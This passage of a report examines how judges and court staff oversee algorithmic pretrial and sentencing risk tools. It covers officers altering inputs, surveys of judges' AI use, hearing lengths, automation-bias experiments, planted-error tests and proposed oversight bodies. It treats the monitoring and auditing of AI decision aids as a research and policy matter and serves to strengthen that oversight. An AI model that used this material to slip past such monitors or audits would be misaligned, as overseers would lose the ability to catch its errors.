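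Virginia's pretrial tool is separate from its sentencing tool and normally requires an interview with the defendant. The tool's questions about employment and past drug abuse leave room for interpretation. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Some officers looked for drug convictions, counselling or failed tests, while another relied on what defendants told her.

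Officers also changed answers on purpose. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between a recommendation to release and one to detain, the officer would change the answers about work and drugs to see whether the recommendation changed. In a few cases it did, and the officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate. Counterfactual explanations provide the same information by listing which changes to the answers would alter the recommendation. They can help a careful officer decide which entries to verify, but a less careful officer can use them to choose which entries to change.

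Virginia also lets officers override a recommendation openly if they write a short justification for the court. State guidelines limit these overrides to 15 per cent of recommendations. Officers can get round the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a note about aggravating or mitigating facts. In another jurisdiction, the head of pretrial services had built a good relationship with the judges and found a way to add her staff's written comments to each file.

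Fear of blame influenced some recommendations. One officer said that if a defendant was accused of rape, the officer would recommend against bond even when the tool recommended release, and then "let the judge override me". The officer was relying on the judge as a safeguard, but a judge who sees the report as the neutral part of the hearing may defer to it, and then neither of them has weighed the risk. One judge in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* described the tool as "right down the middle" between prosecution and defence.

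Even a missing score can mislead a court if the recorded reason for it is false. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that defendants had declined an interview to avoid arranging it. A public defender said that courts held a note about lack of cooperation against the client. Tools such as the PSA avoid this problem because they need no interview, but they still depend on how staff record the facts. A pretrial manager in a rural county told Riley that counties in her state filled in the same database fields differently.

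These interviews are good evidence that officers sometimes alter reports, because officers had little reason to invent stories about bending the rules. The interviews cannot show how often it happens. A judge can weigh the written reason for an open override, but a changed answer about employment may leave no sign in the report, so the judge would have to ask the defendant or the officer about it. Such changes also complicate research on court records, since a recommendation that looks like the tool's may partly be the officer's.

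### What judges know about newer AI systems

Most federal judges in the United States have had no AI training from their court administration, if a recent survey is representative. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, sent a survey to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62 per cent had used an AI tool in their work, most often for legal research, but only 22 per cent did so weekly or daily.

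Of the 108 judges who answered the question about training, 61 per cent said that their court administration had offered none or that they were unsure. About three-quarters of those who recalled an offer had taken it up, or 29 per cent of all who answered, which suggests that judges are willing to attend. Judges who do not care about AI may have skipped both the training and the survey, so true uptake could be lower. The survey did not test what judges had learned, and it covered research and drafting tools, not risk scores.

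Some judges did not know whether their own staff used AI. One reported that a law clerk had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI memo did not exist. The clerk checked the citations, but a judge who does not know that a draft came from AI has no particular reason to look for invented cases.

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* reports on three 2025 focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. Several had tested AI by asking about cases they knew well. One received an answer that clearly drew on the right case but reversed its outcome and added invented citations. The judge said it would have looked plausible to anyone who did not already know the answer. Another would not trust AI to summarise "something that I didn't already know".

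Those judges had found a reliable way to catch errors, but it works only on material the reviewer already knows well, where a summary saves the least time. AI systems have improved since then, so judges probably see fewer of the obvious mistakes that would remind them to check. Some of the judges worried that colleagues who relied on summaries would stop reading the original documents and miss the passage that did not fit.

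One participant expected AI to be free of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, because "the AI doesn't know what you think the answer is". That is true only if the judge's question doesn't reveal what the judge thinks. A judge who asks for cases showing that a defendant is dangerous has given the AI a hint like those planted in the experiments on language models' written reasoning.

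### What judges say and what the records show

In some courts, researchers can compare what judges say they do with what those judges did. The last row of the table is only a rough comparison because it pairs a national survey with records from one city.

| Decision | What judges said | What records show |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing in Virginia | About half always or almost always considered the tool, and a third usually did | 42% of people recommended for an alternative sentence received one |
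| Sentencing in Pennsylvania | 13 of 15 did not regularly consult the tool | No change in how often judges ordered background reports |
| Pretrial release | 79% always or often made decisions in line with the recommendation | Judges in the mid-Atlantic city followed 82% of recommendations |

In the 2016 Virginia sentencing data that Garrett and Monahan obtained, some judges gave an alternative sentence to 7 per cent of the people whom the tool recommended for one, and others to 85 per cent. The state had no completed risk form for about one in eight eligible cases. These figures do not prove that judges exaggerated, because a judge can consider a recommendation and reject it. But they do show that we can infer little about how often judges follow the tool from their saying that they consider it. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody can check whether the judges who claimed to use the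 tool most were the ones who followed it.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* takes the 79 per cent figure from a national survey published in 2019. The figure fits the court records well, but it is weak evidence of how much judges rely on the recommendations, because a judge can often agree with one without having seen it, as the Dane County commissioner did.

Judges' statements in court are also weak evidence of how they use risk scores. In most of the hearings that Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided the day's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite the risk score" and give a brief reason for departing from it. A transcript would show that the judge had mentioned the score, but not whether it had affected the decision.

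Judges also tend to think that the tools are more useful to other judges than to themselves. Garrett and Monahan describe Chanenson and Hyatt's survey of 137 judges in 37 states, in which many believed their own judgement was more accurate than a sentencing tool. In Pennsylvania, seven of the 15 judges told Pruss that they sentenced better than other judges. Nine said that judges do not like being told what to do, but did not think this applied to them. Judges there and in the PSA cities expected the tools to help mainly their less experienced colleagues. In the mid-Atlantic court records, however, experience made no detectable difference to how well judges did.

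Judges' answers to even simple factual questions about their AI use can be unreliable. When Jaitley and colleagues asked how often judges used each of 12 named AI products at work, 38 per cent answered "never" for all of them. When asked what they used AI for, 51 per cent said they did not use it in their work. At least 13 judges must have denied using AI after reporting that they had used one of the products. They may not think of a search feature in a legal database as AI, or may have felt that rare use did not count. Since judges can give inconsistent answers about whether they use AI, their estimates of how much it influences them deserve even less confidence.

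Interviews and surveys are more useful for finding out why judges depart from a recommendation, which court records rarely explain. About six in ten Virginia judges thought that they and their colleagues would give more alternative sentences if they had to write down a reason for refusing one. Money bail fell under a similar rule in Kentucky, which makes this plausible. But two-thirds of the Virginia judges opposed such a requirement, and several objected to the extra paperwork.

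Their most common explanation was that they had too few alternatives to offer. Seven in ten rated the local supply of options such as drug treatment less than adequate, and three-quarters said that more options would change their sentencing. The records support this explanation. Garrett and Monahan found that judges gave more sentences without jail in districts with more treatment services, although those districts may differ in other ways too. One judge reported a 13-week wait for a first interview with the local mental health service. With a wait like that, a judge may understand the tool and agree with its recommendation but still have nowhere to send the defendant.

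## How much time a check takes and how much courts allow

A judge who understands a risk tool and has somewhere to send the defendant still needs time to read the report and question it. In most American courts where someone has timed bail hearings, the median hearing lasts about five minutes, and checking the score is only a small part of the hearing.

### How long hearings last

Some of the best figures for courts that use the PSA come from Illinois. For *Estimating the Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act*, Stemen and colleagues watched online bond hearings in four counties in June and July 2022. The state abolished cash bail on 18 September 2023. *Some Observations*, by Stemen and Griffin, covers 1,008 hearings in eight counties, including the original four, over the following three and a half months.

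| Place | When | Hearings timed | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County (Chicago) | 2022 | 54 | 4 minutes |
| Lake County | 2022 | 26 | 5 minutes |
| Winnebago County | 2022 | 35 | 5.5 minutes |
| McLean County | 2022 | 33 | 3 minutes |
| Same four counties, all hearings | Late 2023 | Part of the 1,008 | 4 to 7 minutes, depending on the county |
| Same four counties, detention hearings | Late 2023 | Part of the 1,008 | 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county |

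In the four minutes a Cook County hearing took, the judge asked the defendant's name, appointed a public defender if necessary and read the charges. A pretrial officer read the PSA scores, the prosecutor described the crime and the defendant's record, the defence lawyer replied, and the judge announced a decision and the next court date. Judges gave a reason for their decision in 52 per cent of the Cook County cases and 12 per cent of the McLean County cases.

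Hearings elsewhere have been even shorter. Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, describes the record of a lawsuit against Harris County, Texas, which led to a ruling in 2017. Up to 45 people in a row had video hearings of one or two minutes each, almost never with a lawyer. The county's schedule set bail by offence, in effect a very crude recommendation, and hearing officers departed from it in about 18 per cent of cases in 2015. A judge reviewed the amount one business day later and changed it in fewer than 1 per cent of misdemeanour cases.

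A legislature can lengthen the hearings that matter most, as Illinois did when it reformed bail. Judges there can now order detention only if prosecutors ask for it, and prosecutors can ask only for certain charges, so most hearings concern only the conditions of release and remain short. In the first month, detention hearings in Cook County averaged more than 22 minutes over three days of observation, according to *Doing Without Cash Bail in Illinois*. Before the reform, the six hearings in which prosecutors asked the judge to deny bail had a median of 13 minutes. Stemen and Griffin also found that judges now always gave reasons when detention was at issue, whereas before the reform they gave none for between 49 and 88 per cent of bond decisions. The observers did not measure whether the longer hearings produced better decisions.

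### Time before the hearing

A short hearing would matter less if the judge had studied the file beforehand. Courts differ on this, and nobody seems to have measured how long judges spend reading. The mid-Atlantic judges worked from a written report they received before the hearing. In the large city court that Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) examine in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, judges generally knew nothing about a case until the hearing began, and defence lawyers typically met their clients just before it. The hearing was therefore almost the only time anyone in the courtroom had to consider the case.

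Their data cover about 96,000 decisions by 41 judges from 2010 to 2015, and the researchers also used them to test whether judges tire over a long day. After adjusting for differences between cases, they found that release rates fell by about 6 percentage points between 10 am and 1 pm, and by a similar amount before the dinner break on the evening shift. Release rates did not recover straight after the meal and stayed level for the rest of the shift. The rate at which judges agreed with prosecutors' bail requests did not change with the time of day. Tiredness seems to explain little of what these judges did, though the study measured how often they released people, not how accurate their decisions were.

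Some counties have moved preparation out of the courtroom. The Safety and Justice Challenge's *Changing the Initial Appearance Process* (2025) reports that defence agencies in Cook County, in Multnomah County, Oregon, and in Lucas County, Ohio, now reach people almost immediately after they enter jail and gather facts about them before the first hearing. A lawyer who already knows that a client missed an earlier hearing because he was in hospital can tell the judge in one sentence.

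### What hurrying does to people who get advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 online participants to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants had no timer, while others saw one that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without a timer first, then with one. A second-best answer earns half a mark in the accuracy figure.

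| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| AI advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Person decides, then sees advice | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, those under time pressure accepted far more of its poor answers. Their accuracy hardly fell, presumably because they also accepted more of its good answers. A court that tracked only overall accuracy could miss that its judges were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

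In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off. People who had worked with the timer on kept about the same pace when it was off. Judges used to four-minute hearings might likewise not slow down at first if their dockets became lighter.

Extra time helps most when the reviewer knows enough to use it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people learned to predict whether students would pass a course and then made 36 predictions with an AI's help. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these errors 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. In the other 28 cases they disagreed with the AI only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. Only 58 per cent of the 36 AI predictions they saw were correct, so the AI must have made about seven mistakes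 of its own in those 28 cases. Participants apparently knew nothing that would have helped them spot these. A judge who looks at a PSA score for an extra minute is in the same position unless they use the minute to read a court record or question the defendant.

Professionals also rely on advice more when they are short of time. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 trained pathology staff estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. On an index where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer in 7 per cent of estimates in both conditions. The average error in those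 cases was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it, but each average rests on only 19 estimates. In a longer analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that more experienced staff relied on the AI less. They also note that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less.

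Fluent explanations may be especially risky when people are in a hurry. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI adviser that was wrong half the time. In some rounds, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. When they saw explanations written by ChatGPT, this time limit made them significantly worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They took about 20 seconds per review, so they rushed more than the limit required.

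### Making people decide first

A court could ask judges to write down a provisional decision before they see the score. In the alien experiment, people under time pressure who decided first followed fewer of the AI's poor answers, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, such as delaying the advice. The 199 participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, these methods cut the share who followed it from 64 to 48 per cent. But only 27 per cent then found the right ingredient, compared with 49 per cent of people who had no AI, and accuracy across all the meals was no better than with ordinary advice.

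The benefit can also disappear once people see the advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 members of the public criminal cases in which the witness statements pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted them. That case was judged correctly by 66 per cent of the people who answered before seeing the AI's assessment and 37 per cent of those who answered afterwards. When the first group then saw the assessment and could revise their answers, only 43 per cent were right, and the remaining difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Few of them had switched to the AI's answer, but many had moved to "medium" probability of guilt, which was the final answer of 32 of the 74. A judge who did the same might order moderate supervision for someone who needed none.

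A check may work better if the reviewer never sees the algorithm's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's leading answers to questions it was unsure about did better when the AI was right, but did not improve meaningfully when it was wrong. People who worked on separate parts of the problem without seeing its answers did not show this pattern. A court could likewise ask a clerk whether a defendant missed a particular hearing, without showing the clerk the score.

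### A time budget for one case

No study appears to have measured the shortest time in which a judge can check a risk score effectively. Measuring this would require planting errors in reports, randomly assigning judges different amounts of time, and counting both the errors they caught and the sound recommendations they overrode. The times below are therefore estimates for a simple points-based tool. The quick check assumes that both lawyers are present and nobody disputes the record. The full check assumes that someone has to look up an entry or two.

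| Step | Quick check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the inputs against the record | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| See which inputs drove the score | 0.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Look for relevant facts the tool lacks | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Record reasons | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| **Total** | **4.5 minutes** | **13 minutes** |

As a rough comparison, the eight judges in the study by Yacoby and colleagues finished an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour, or one every 14 minutes. That hour included a tutorial, and the judges had to explain their thinking as they worked, but they had no records to look up and no lawyers to hear.

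Courts have resisted the last step most openly. Smith proposes written reasons whenever a judge imposes bail or conditions, partly because writing them would make the judge engage with the facts. In the Harris County case in 2018, a federal appeals court rejected a written-reasons requirement because of the number of opinions judges would have to write. Another refused in 2022 to require even spoken reasons based on the legal factors. Smith replies that a system without time to explain why it is jailing someone is prosecuting too many people. He accepts that busy judges might respond with stock phrases, which would take seconds and would not show whether the judge had checked anything. *Detention Hearings Without Lawyers* (ACLU of Texas, 2024) covers 686 hearings in Travis County, Texas, from early 2024. Magistrates gave no rationale for the bond in 73 per cent of them. The defendants had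 no lawyer and usually could not see the pretrial report, so nobody else in the hearing could do the first or third step for the judge.

### From one case to a day's docket

Observers in Cook County saw 54 cases in three days, an average of 18 a day. The table compares that docket with the longest run of hearings in Harris County. The two right-hand columns cover only the check itself. Reading the charges, appointing a lawyer and setting a date would take extra time, although the lawyers' arguments would do part of the search for missing facts.

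| Cases in a day | Approximate length of the actual hearings | Quick checks | Full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (Cook County, 2022) | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes | 3 hours 54 minutes |
| 45 (Harris County, before 2017) | 45 to 90 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes | 9 hours 45 minutes |

The day shift in the court Shroff and Vamvourellis studied ran from 9 am to 5 pm with 75 minutes for lunch, which left 6 hours 45 minutes for cases. In that time, a judge could fully check 18 cases and still hear them properly, but could not fully check 45. By these estimates, the four-minute hearing is partly a scheduling choice in a court with a moderate caseload, but a real constraint in a very busy one.

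Even the busy court could fit in these checks if it sorted its cases. If the judge gave a quick check to 34 of the 45 cases and a full check to the 11 in which someone might go to jail, the total would be just under five hours. Illinois already does something similar by holding long hearings only when prosecutors seek detention. Sorting cases this way also gives more time to those where a mistake would do the most harm, if wrongful detention is worse than wrongful release.

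The other way to save time is to have someone confirm the inputs before the hearing. That would cut a full check on the bench from 13 minutes to 9, though somebody would have to pay for the staff. Checking 45 cases would still fill the whole shift.

Overseers may not use the time they are given to check. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI described staying busy with a system without thinking about what it produced, and under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output. Checking time stamps, as Laux and Ruschemeier suggest, can reveal rushed decisions but can't establish that a slow decision was careful.

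### Why an audit cannot happen on the bench

A judge cannot determine during a hearing, however long, whether 35 per cent is the right figure for people with a missed-court score of 4. To estimate that share to within 3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst needs about 970 released people with that score. If three of a judge's 18 daily cases involved such people, reaching that number would take more than 320 court days, and the last of those cases would still have to close before anyone knew the outcome.

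An analyst with the whole county's records can avoid most of that wait, but still has to match jail, court and arrest files, decide what counts as a missed hearing, and compare scores with outcomes. This probably takes several weeks with clean data and much longer without it, though published audits rarely report the hours.

An analysis of bail decisions may still not give a clear answer. CCRE (2025), a research group at the University of Memphis, found that judicial commissioners in a Tennessee county released fewer people without money bail after 1 July 2024. On that day, a state law making public safety the first priority in setting bail took effect, and a new judge began supervising the commissioners. The analysts could not easily separate the effects of the two changes.

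## Proposals to train, certify and staff overseers

During a hearing, a judge can check the entries in a report and ask about facts the tool lacks, but cannot audit the tool itself. Some reformers want to prepare judges better for those checks through courses, certificates and tests. Others want to give part of the job to court staff, outside experts or a separate body. A useful proposal has to give overseers something they are short of, which may be knowledge, information, authority or time, and most courses provide only knowledge.

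### What courses for judges contain

Virginia's new judges saw two slides about their sentencing tool, and most of the US federal judges who answered a recent survey did not recall their court administration offering AI training. International programmes are much larger, but their published totals tend to count people reached. UNESCO's *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary*, a set of teaching materials, reports that the organisation's judges' initiative has reached 35,000 judges and other court professionals from more than 160 countries, a count that does not measure whether any of them would notice a wrong entry in a report.

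Pakistan offers much better evidence, although it concerns a writing and research assistant rather than a risk tool. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and a course designed around it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got a general course but no assistant. JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4, now an old model. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that it searched about 129,000 rulings and laws, picked the ten most relevant passages and wrote an answer with citations.

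The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, after court hours. Ash, who taught it, says it covered the tool's capacities and limitations, which Article 14 of the AI Act also lists first among the things an overseer should understand. According to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), the assistant and appropriate training together raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3 per cent, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

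The most useful comparison here is between the two groups with the assistant, because they had the same software and differed only in their course. Judging by the chat logs, the targeted course seems to have moved judges towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers take longer to verify. So nine hours of teaching may change what judges ask an AI system to do, which could reduce the number of errors that reach them even if they get no better at spotting errors. Judges have no such choice with a risk score, because it is included in the file whether or not anyone asked for it.

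The trial measured output and the quality of judgments, so its results cannot show what share of the assistant's mistakes judges caught. To measure that, the researchers would have had to put known mistakes into some of the assistant's answers and see which judges found them.

### How a course changed federal judges' rulings

Courses can change what judges decide, sometimes for years. The strongest evidence comes from the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive economics course that almost half of US federal judges took between 1976 and 1999. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studies its effects using all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million sentencing decisions in the trial courts.

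They compared each judge with the same judge before the course. In simplified form, their model is

ruling = *judge* + *circuit and year* + β × *after*

where *judge* is that person's usual tendency, *circuit and year* is the tendency of that region's courts in that year, and *after* is 1 once the judge has taken the course and 0 before. The effect of the course is β. Suppose a judge ruled against regulators in 40 per cent of cases before attending and 52 per cent afterwards, while colleagues who did not attend went from 40 to 45 per cent over the same years. The model would credit the course with 7 points of the 12-point rise.

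This method would mislead if judges signed up just as their views were changing anyway. That is less likely because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, often had more applicants than places, and admitted people in the order they applied. Ash and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for characteristics that predicted when a judge would attend.

After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed more or longer criminal sentences. In an earlier version of the study, Ash and colleagues found that judges who had not attended also began to use more economic language after being randomly assigned to cases with colleagues who had attended.

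Anyone designing a course on risk tools can take encouragement from the finding that experienced judges can learn from outsiders and pass on what they learn. But the study measured which way judges' decisions shifted, such as towards longer sentences, and not whether the decisions became more accurate. By that measure, a course that made judges stricter towards everyone with a high risk score would also show a strong effect. The Manne course also ran far longer than most AI courses and taught a whole way of reasoning, so its influence does not show that an hour on automation bias would have any effect.

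Kayani (2026), a smaller study in Pakistan, reports that a short economics course significantly improved a measure of judges' rationality in at least one of the statistical models tried. This result is harder to interpret because a researcher who tries several models may get a significant result in one by chance.

### Certificates for the people who do the scoring

Some staff who produce risk scores already need a certificate. Ohio law requires employees who use the state's risk assessment system to be trained and certified by an approved trainer, and US probation officers must be certified before they use the federal tool for people under supervision. These tools rely partly on interviews, so two officers can score the same answer differently.

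Certifying officers in scoring would help reduce the disagreement Riley found among Virginia officers over what counts as employment, but it would do little to stop an officer who knows the rule from changing the answer to get a different recommendation. For a tool like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which needs no interview, the harder skill is matching records to the right person.

Judges who read an algorithm's score usually do not need a certificate. Extending the certification requirement to them would be simple if the certificate only recorded attendance at training, but attendance does not show that a judge paid attention. A certificate that requires passing a test is more useful, but someone has to decide what the test should cover.

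### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of ways to test whether oversight meets the requirements of the AI Act. One that takes little effort is a checklist, on which an auditor records whether the overseer has heard about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. A court could meet all three criteria even if its overseers had never caught an error.

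A more expensive option is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two kinds of training or two screen designs. An experiment measures what matters under the law, but it needs people who know how to run such studies. The results may not apply to another court, and they may become outdated if the software or staff change.

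Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist tends to give a clear result even when oversight is poor. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, borrows much from experimental methods in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist includes training exercises built on known failures, regular tests of how staff decide without the system, and planted anomalies, with a record of how quickly and accurately each person responds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise defines competence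 in terms of training that includes cases known to be wrong.

### A test with planted errors

A court could build such a test from closed cases. Staff could take 60 old PSA reports and the court records behind them, confirm that all the entries are right, and then change one entry in each of 20 reports. They might list a missed hearing twice, add another person's conviction, or show a dismissed charge as still pending. They should choose changes that alter the recommendation, which they could find using a counterfactual list. Some of the 40 untouched reports should contain entries that look odd but are correct, such as two missed hearings in different courts on the same day. Otherwise, test takers could avoid false alarms too easily.

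Suppose a judge questions 14 of the 20 altered reports (a hit rate of 70 per cent) and 4 of the 40 sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent). The table applies these rates to a court where 5 per cent of reports contain an error of this kind, a figure chosen for illustration.

| | Test: 60 reports | Court: 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 20 | 50 |
| Errors the judge questions | 14 | 35 |
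| Sound reports the judge questions | 4 | 95 |
| Share of the judge's doubts that are justified | 78% | 27% |

A judge who did very well in the test would still be wrong about most of the reports they questioned in court, because errors are much rarer there. If the judge overrode every recommendation they doubted, the number of wrong ones per 1,000 reports would rise from 50 to 110. If the judge instead had a clerk check the record first, and the record was always right, only 15 would be wrong. The clerk would need to do 130 look-ups, which would take about 8 hours 40 minutes at four minutes each.

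The test should therefore let judges consult the records, and should count look-ups separately from overrides. The test could also help show what a judge lacks. A judge who finds 8 of the 20 errors with four minutes per file, but 16 with thirteen minutes, needs more time more than further training. A judge who does badly with the report alone but well with the court record beside it lacks information. If judges find errors in the test but let similar ones pass in real hearings, the court should ask what happens to people who override the algorithm's recommendations.

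A court could use the same files to test for selective adherence by giving half the judges a version in which the defendant belongs to a different ethnic group. If judges question the same wrong entry more often for defendants of one ethnic group, the facts of the case cannot explain the difference.

Twenty planted errors per judge are too few to rank individual judges. A judge who catches 14 of 20 could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. A court can still use the same test to evaluate a course if it randomly chooses which judges take the course first. To detect a rise in the hit rate from 50 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 90 planted errors in each group, or five judges with 20 each. One judge's answers tend to resemble each other, so it would be safer to recruit two or three times as many judges.

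The questions need testing too. Kayani found flaws in some questions by using item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker candidates. If the best reviewers miss a planted error more often than the worst reviewers do, the error is probably ambiguous and the court should drop it.

Planting errors in live cases is a more realistic test than using old files, but it is riskier. The EDPS checklist limits the practice to situations where it cannot affect the people concerned, and in a bail court, a planted error that the judge misses could put someone in jail. Old files avoid that danger, but judges who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

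### Why wrong predictions make poor test questions

A test that also included cases in which the tool predicted wrongly, such as a defendant with a low score who disappeared, would mark people on luck. If 35 per cent of people with a missed-court score of 4 miss a hearing, a judge who picks people from that group at random as likely to miss one will be right about 35 per cent of the time. To show with reasonable confidence that a judge who is right half the time is doing better than chance, the test would need about 80 picks, and the judge would have to read many more files to make them.

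The selective labels problem applies here too, so a judge who is good at spotting the most dangerous defendants could not show it if colleagues had already detained them all. An old file also leaves out anything the judge would have learned by questioning the defendant.

Fairness is even harder to test. Langer and colleagues point out that it has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so examiners would first have to choose one. An accurate certificate would cover only whether the holder finds wrong inputs and leaves correct ones alone, because that is what the test can measure.

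### Moving part of the job to an institution

A judge who passed every test would still have only a few minutes for each case and no way to measure the tool's error rate. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines what happens if European courts make the judges who use high-risk systems responsible for overseeing them under the AI Act. Banks considers judges' duties, skills, motives and biases, concludes that the task is too much for judges alone, and proposes another way to involve them in oversight.

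*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, asks whether judges have the abilities the Act assumes and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that judges should not bear responsibility alone, because they may lack full control over the systems. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that would share this responsibility, have a say in how the systems are designed, and provide human review of their output.

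Evidence from American courts supports the diagnosis. No judge in Multnomah County could have discovered how weak the violence flag was by seeing a few cases a day, and even the Dane County commissioner misjudged whether the tool was helping.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone prepared and placed to monitor a process and step in when necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Such a person is not a necessary link in each decision. Someone who has to approve every output, and does so without real judgement, is not an overseer. A bail judge is a necessary link, because nobody is released or jailed without an order, so under this definition the judge is the decision-maker and the court still needs an overseer.

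The distinction between a decision-maker and an overseer is partly a matter of wording, because a judge who finds a wrong entry has corrected an error whatever we call the role. But it also reveals a practical gap, because many courts have filled the position of decision-maker and assumed that this also filled the position of overseer.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three ways a person can oversee decisions: approve each one, watch for exceptions and step in, or set the aims and review results in bulk. Approving each decision gives the most control, but it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Bulk review can handle high volume but finds harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes. The table illustrates one way to do this in a county that uses the PSA, and it comes from neither Banks nor the Tilburg paper.

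| Task | Who does it | Power they need |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the entries in one report | Pretrial officer or clerk, with the defence lawyer | To correct the report before the hearing |
| Weigh facts the tool lacks | Judge | To depart from the recommendation |
| Measure error rates and calibration | Analyst working for an oversight body | To obtain jail, arrest and court records |
| Change the recommendations | The local team that wrote the grid | To amend the grid |
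| Stop using a tool that performs badly | Oversight body or chief judge | To suspend it |

Many of the members needed already sit on the local teams that write PSA grids. Those teams would also need an analyst, someone to speak for defendants and the public, and a duty to keep meeting after the tool goes live. The power in the last row matters most, because a body that can only advise may produce a good audit that nobody acts on. The EDPS checklist includes a similar power for ordinary staff, who should be able to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault.

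### Two reviewers instead of one

The EDPS checklist also calls for more than one person to check high-stakes decisions independently, with a set procedure for settling disagreements. Whether this helps depends on the procedure. The next table compares several procedures on 100 recommendations, using the tool and the reviewer from the earlier worked example and assuming that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

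| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 20 |
| One reviewer | 60% | 20% | 24 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 84% | 36% | 32 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 36% | 4% | 16 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 65% | 10% | 15 |

Adding a second reviewer makes the results worse if either one can override the recommendation alone. If both must agree to override it, errors fall below about 18, the fewest a single reviewer of this skill can achieve at any threshold. A third reviewer reduces errors slightly further, but the court would need one in about 35 of every 100 cases.

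The real gain would be smaller, because two judges who read the same report in the same courthouse will often make the same mistake. The agreement rule would also leave uncorrected 64 per cent of wrongful recommendations to detain. A court that considers wrongful detention the worse error might let either reviewer order release, accepting that more hearings would be missed.

A busy bail court cannot assign a second judge to every case. Asking for a second opinion only when the first judge is about to detain someone would be more realistic. Illinois already reserves its longer hearings for cases in which someone may be detained.

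### Experts for the court and for the defence

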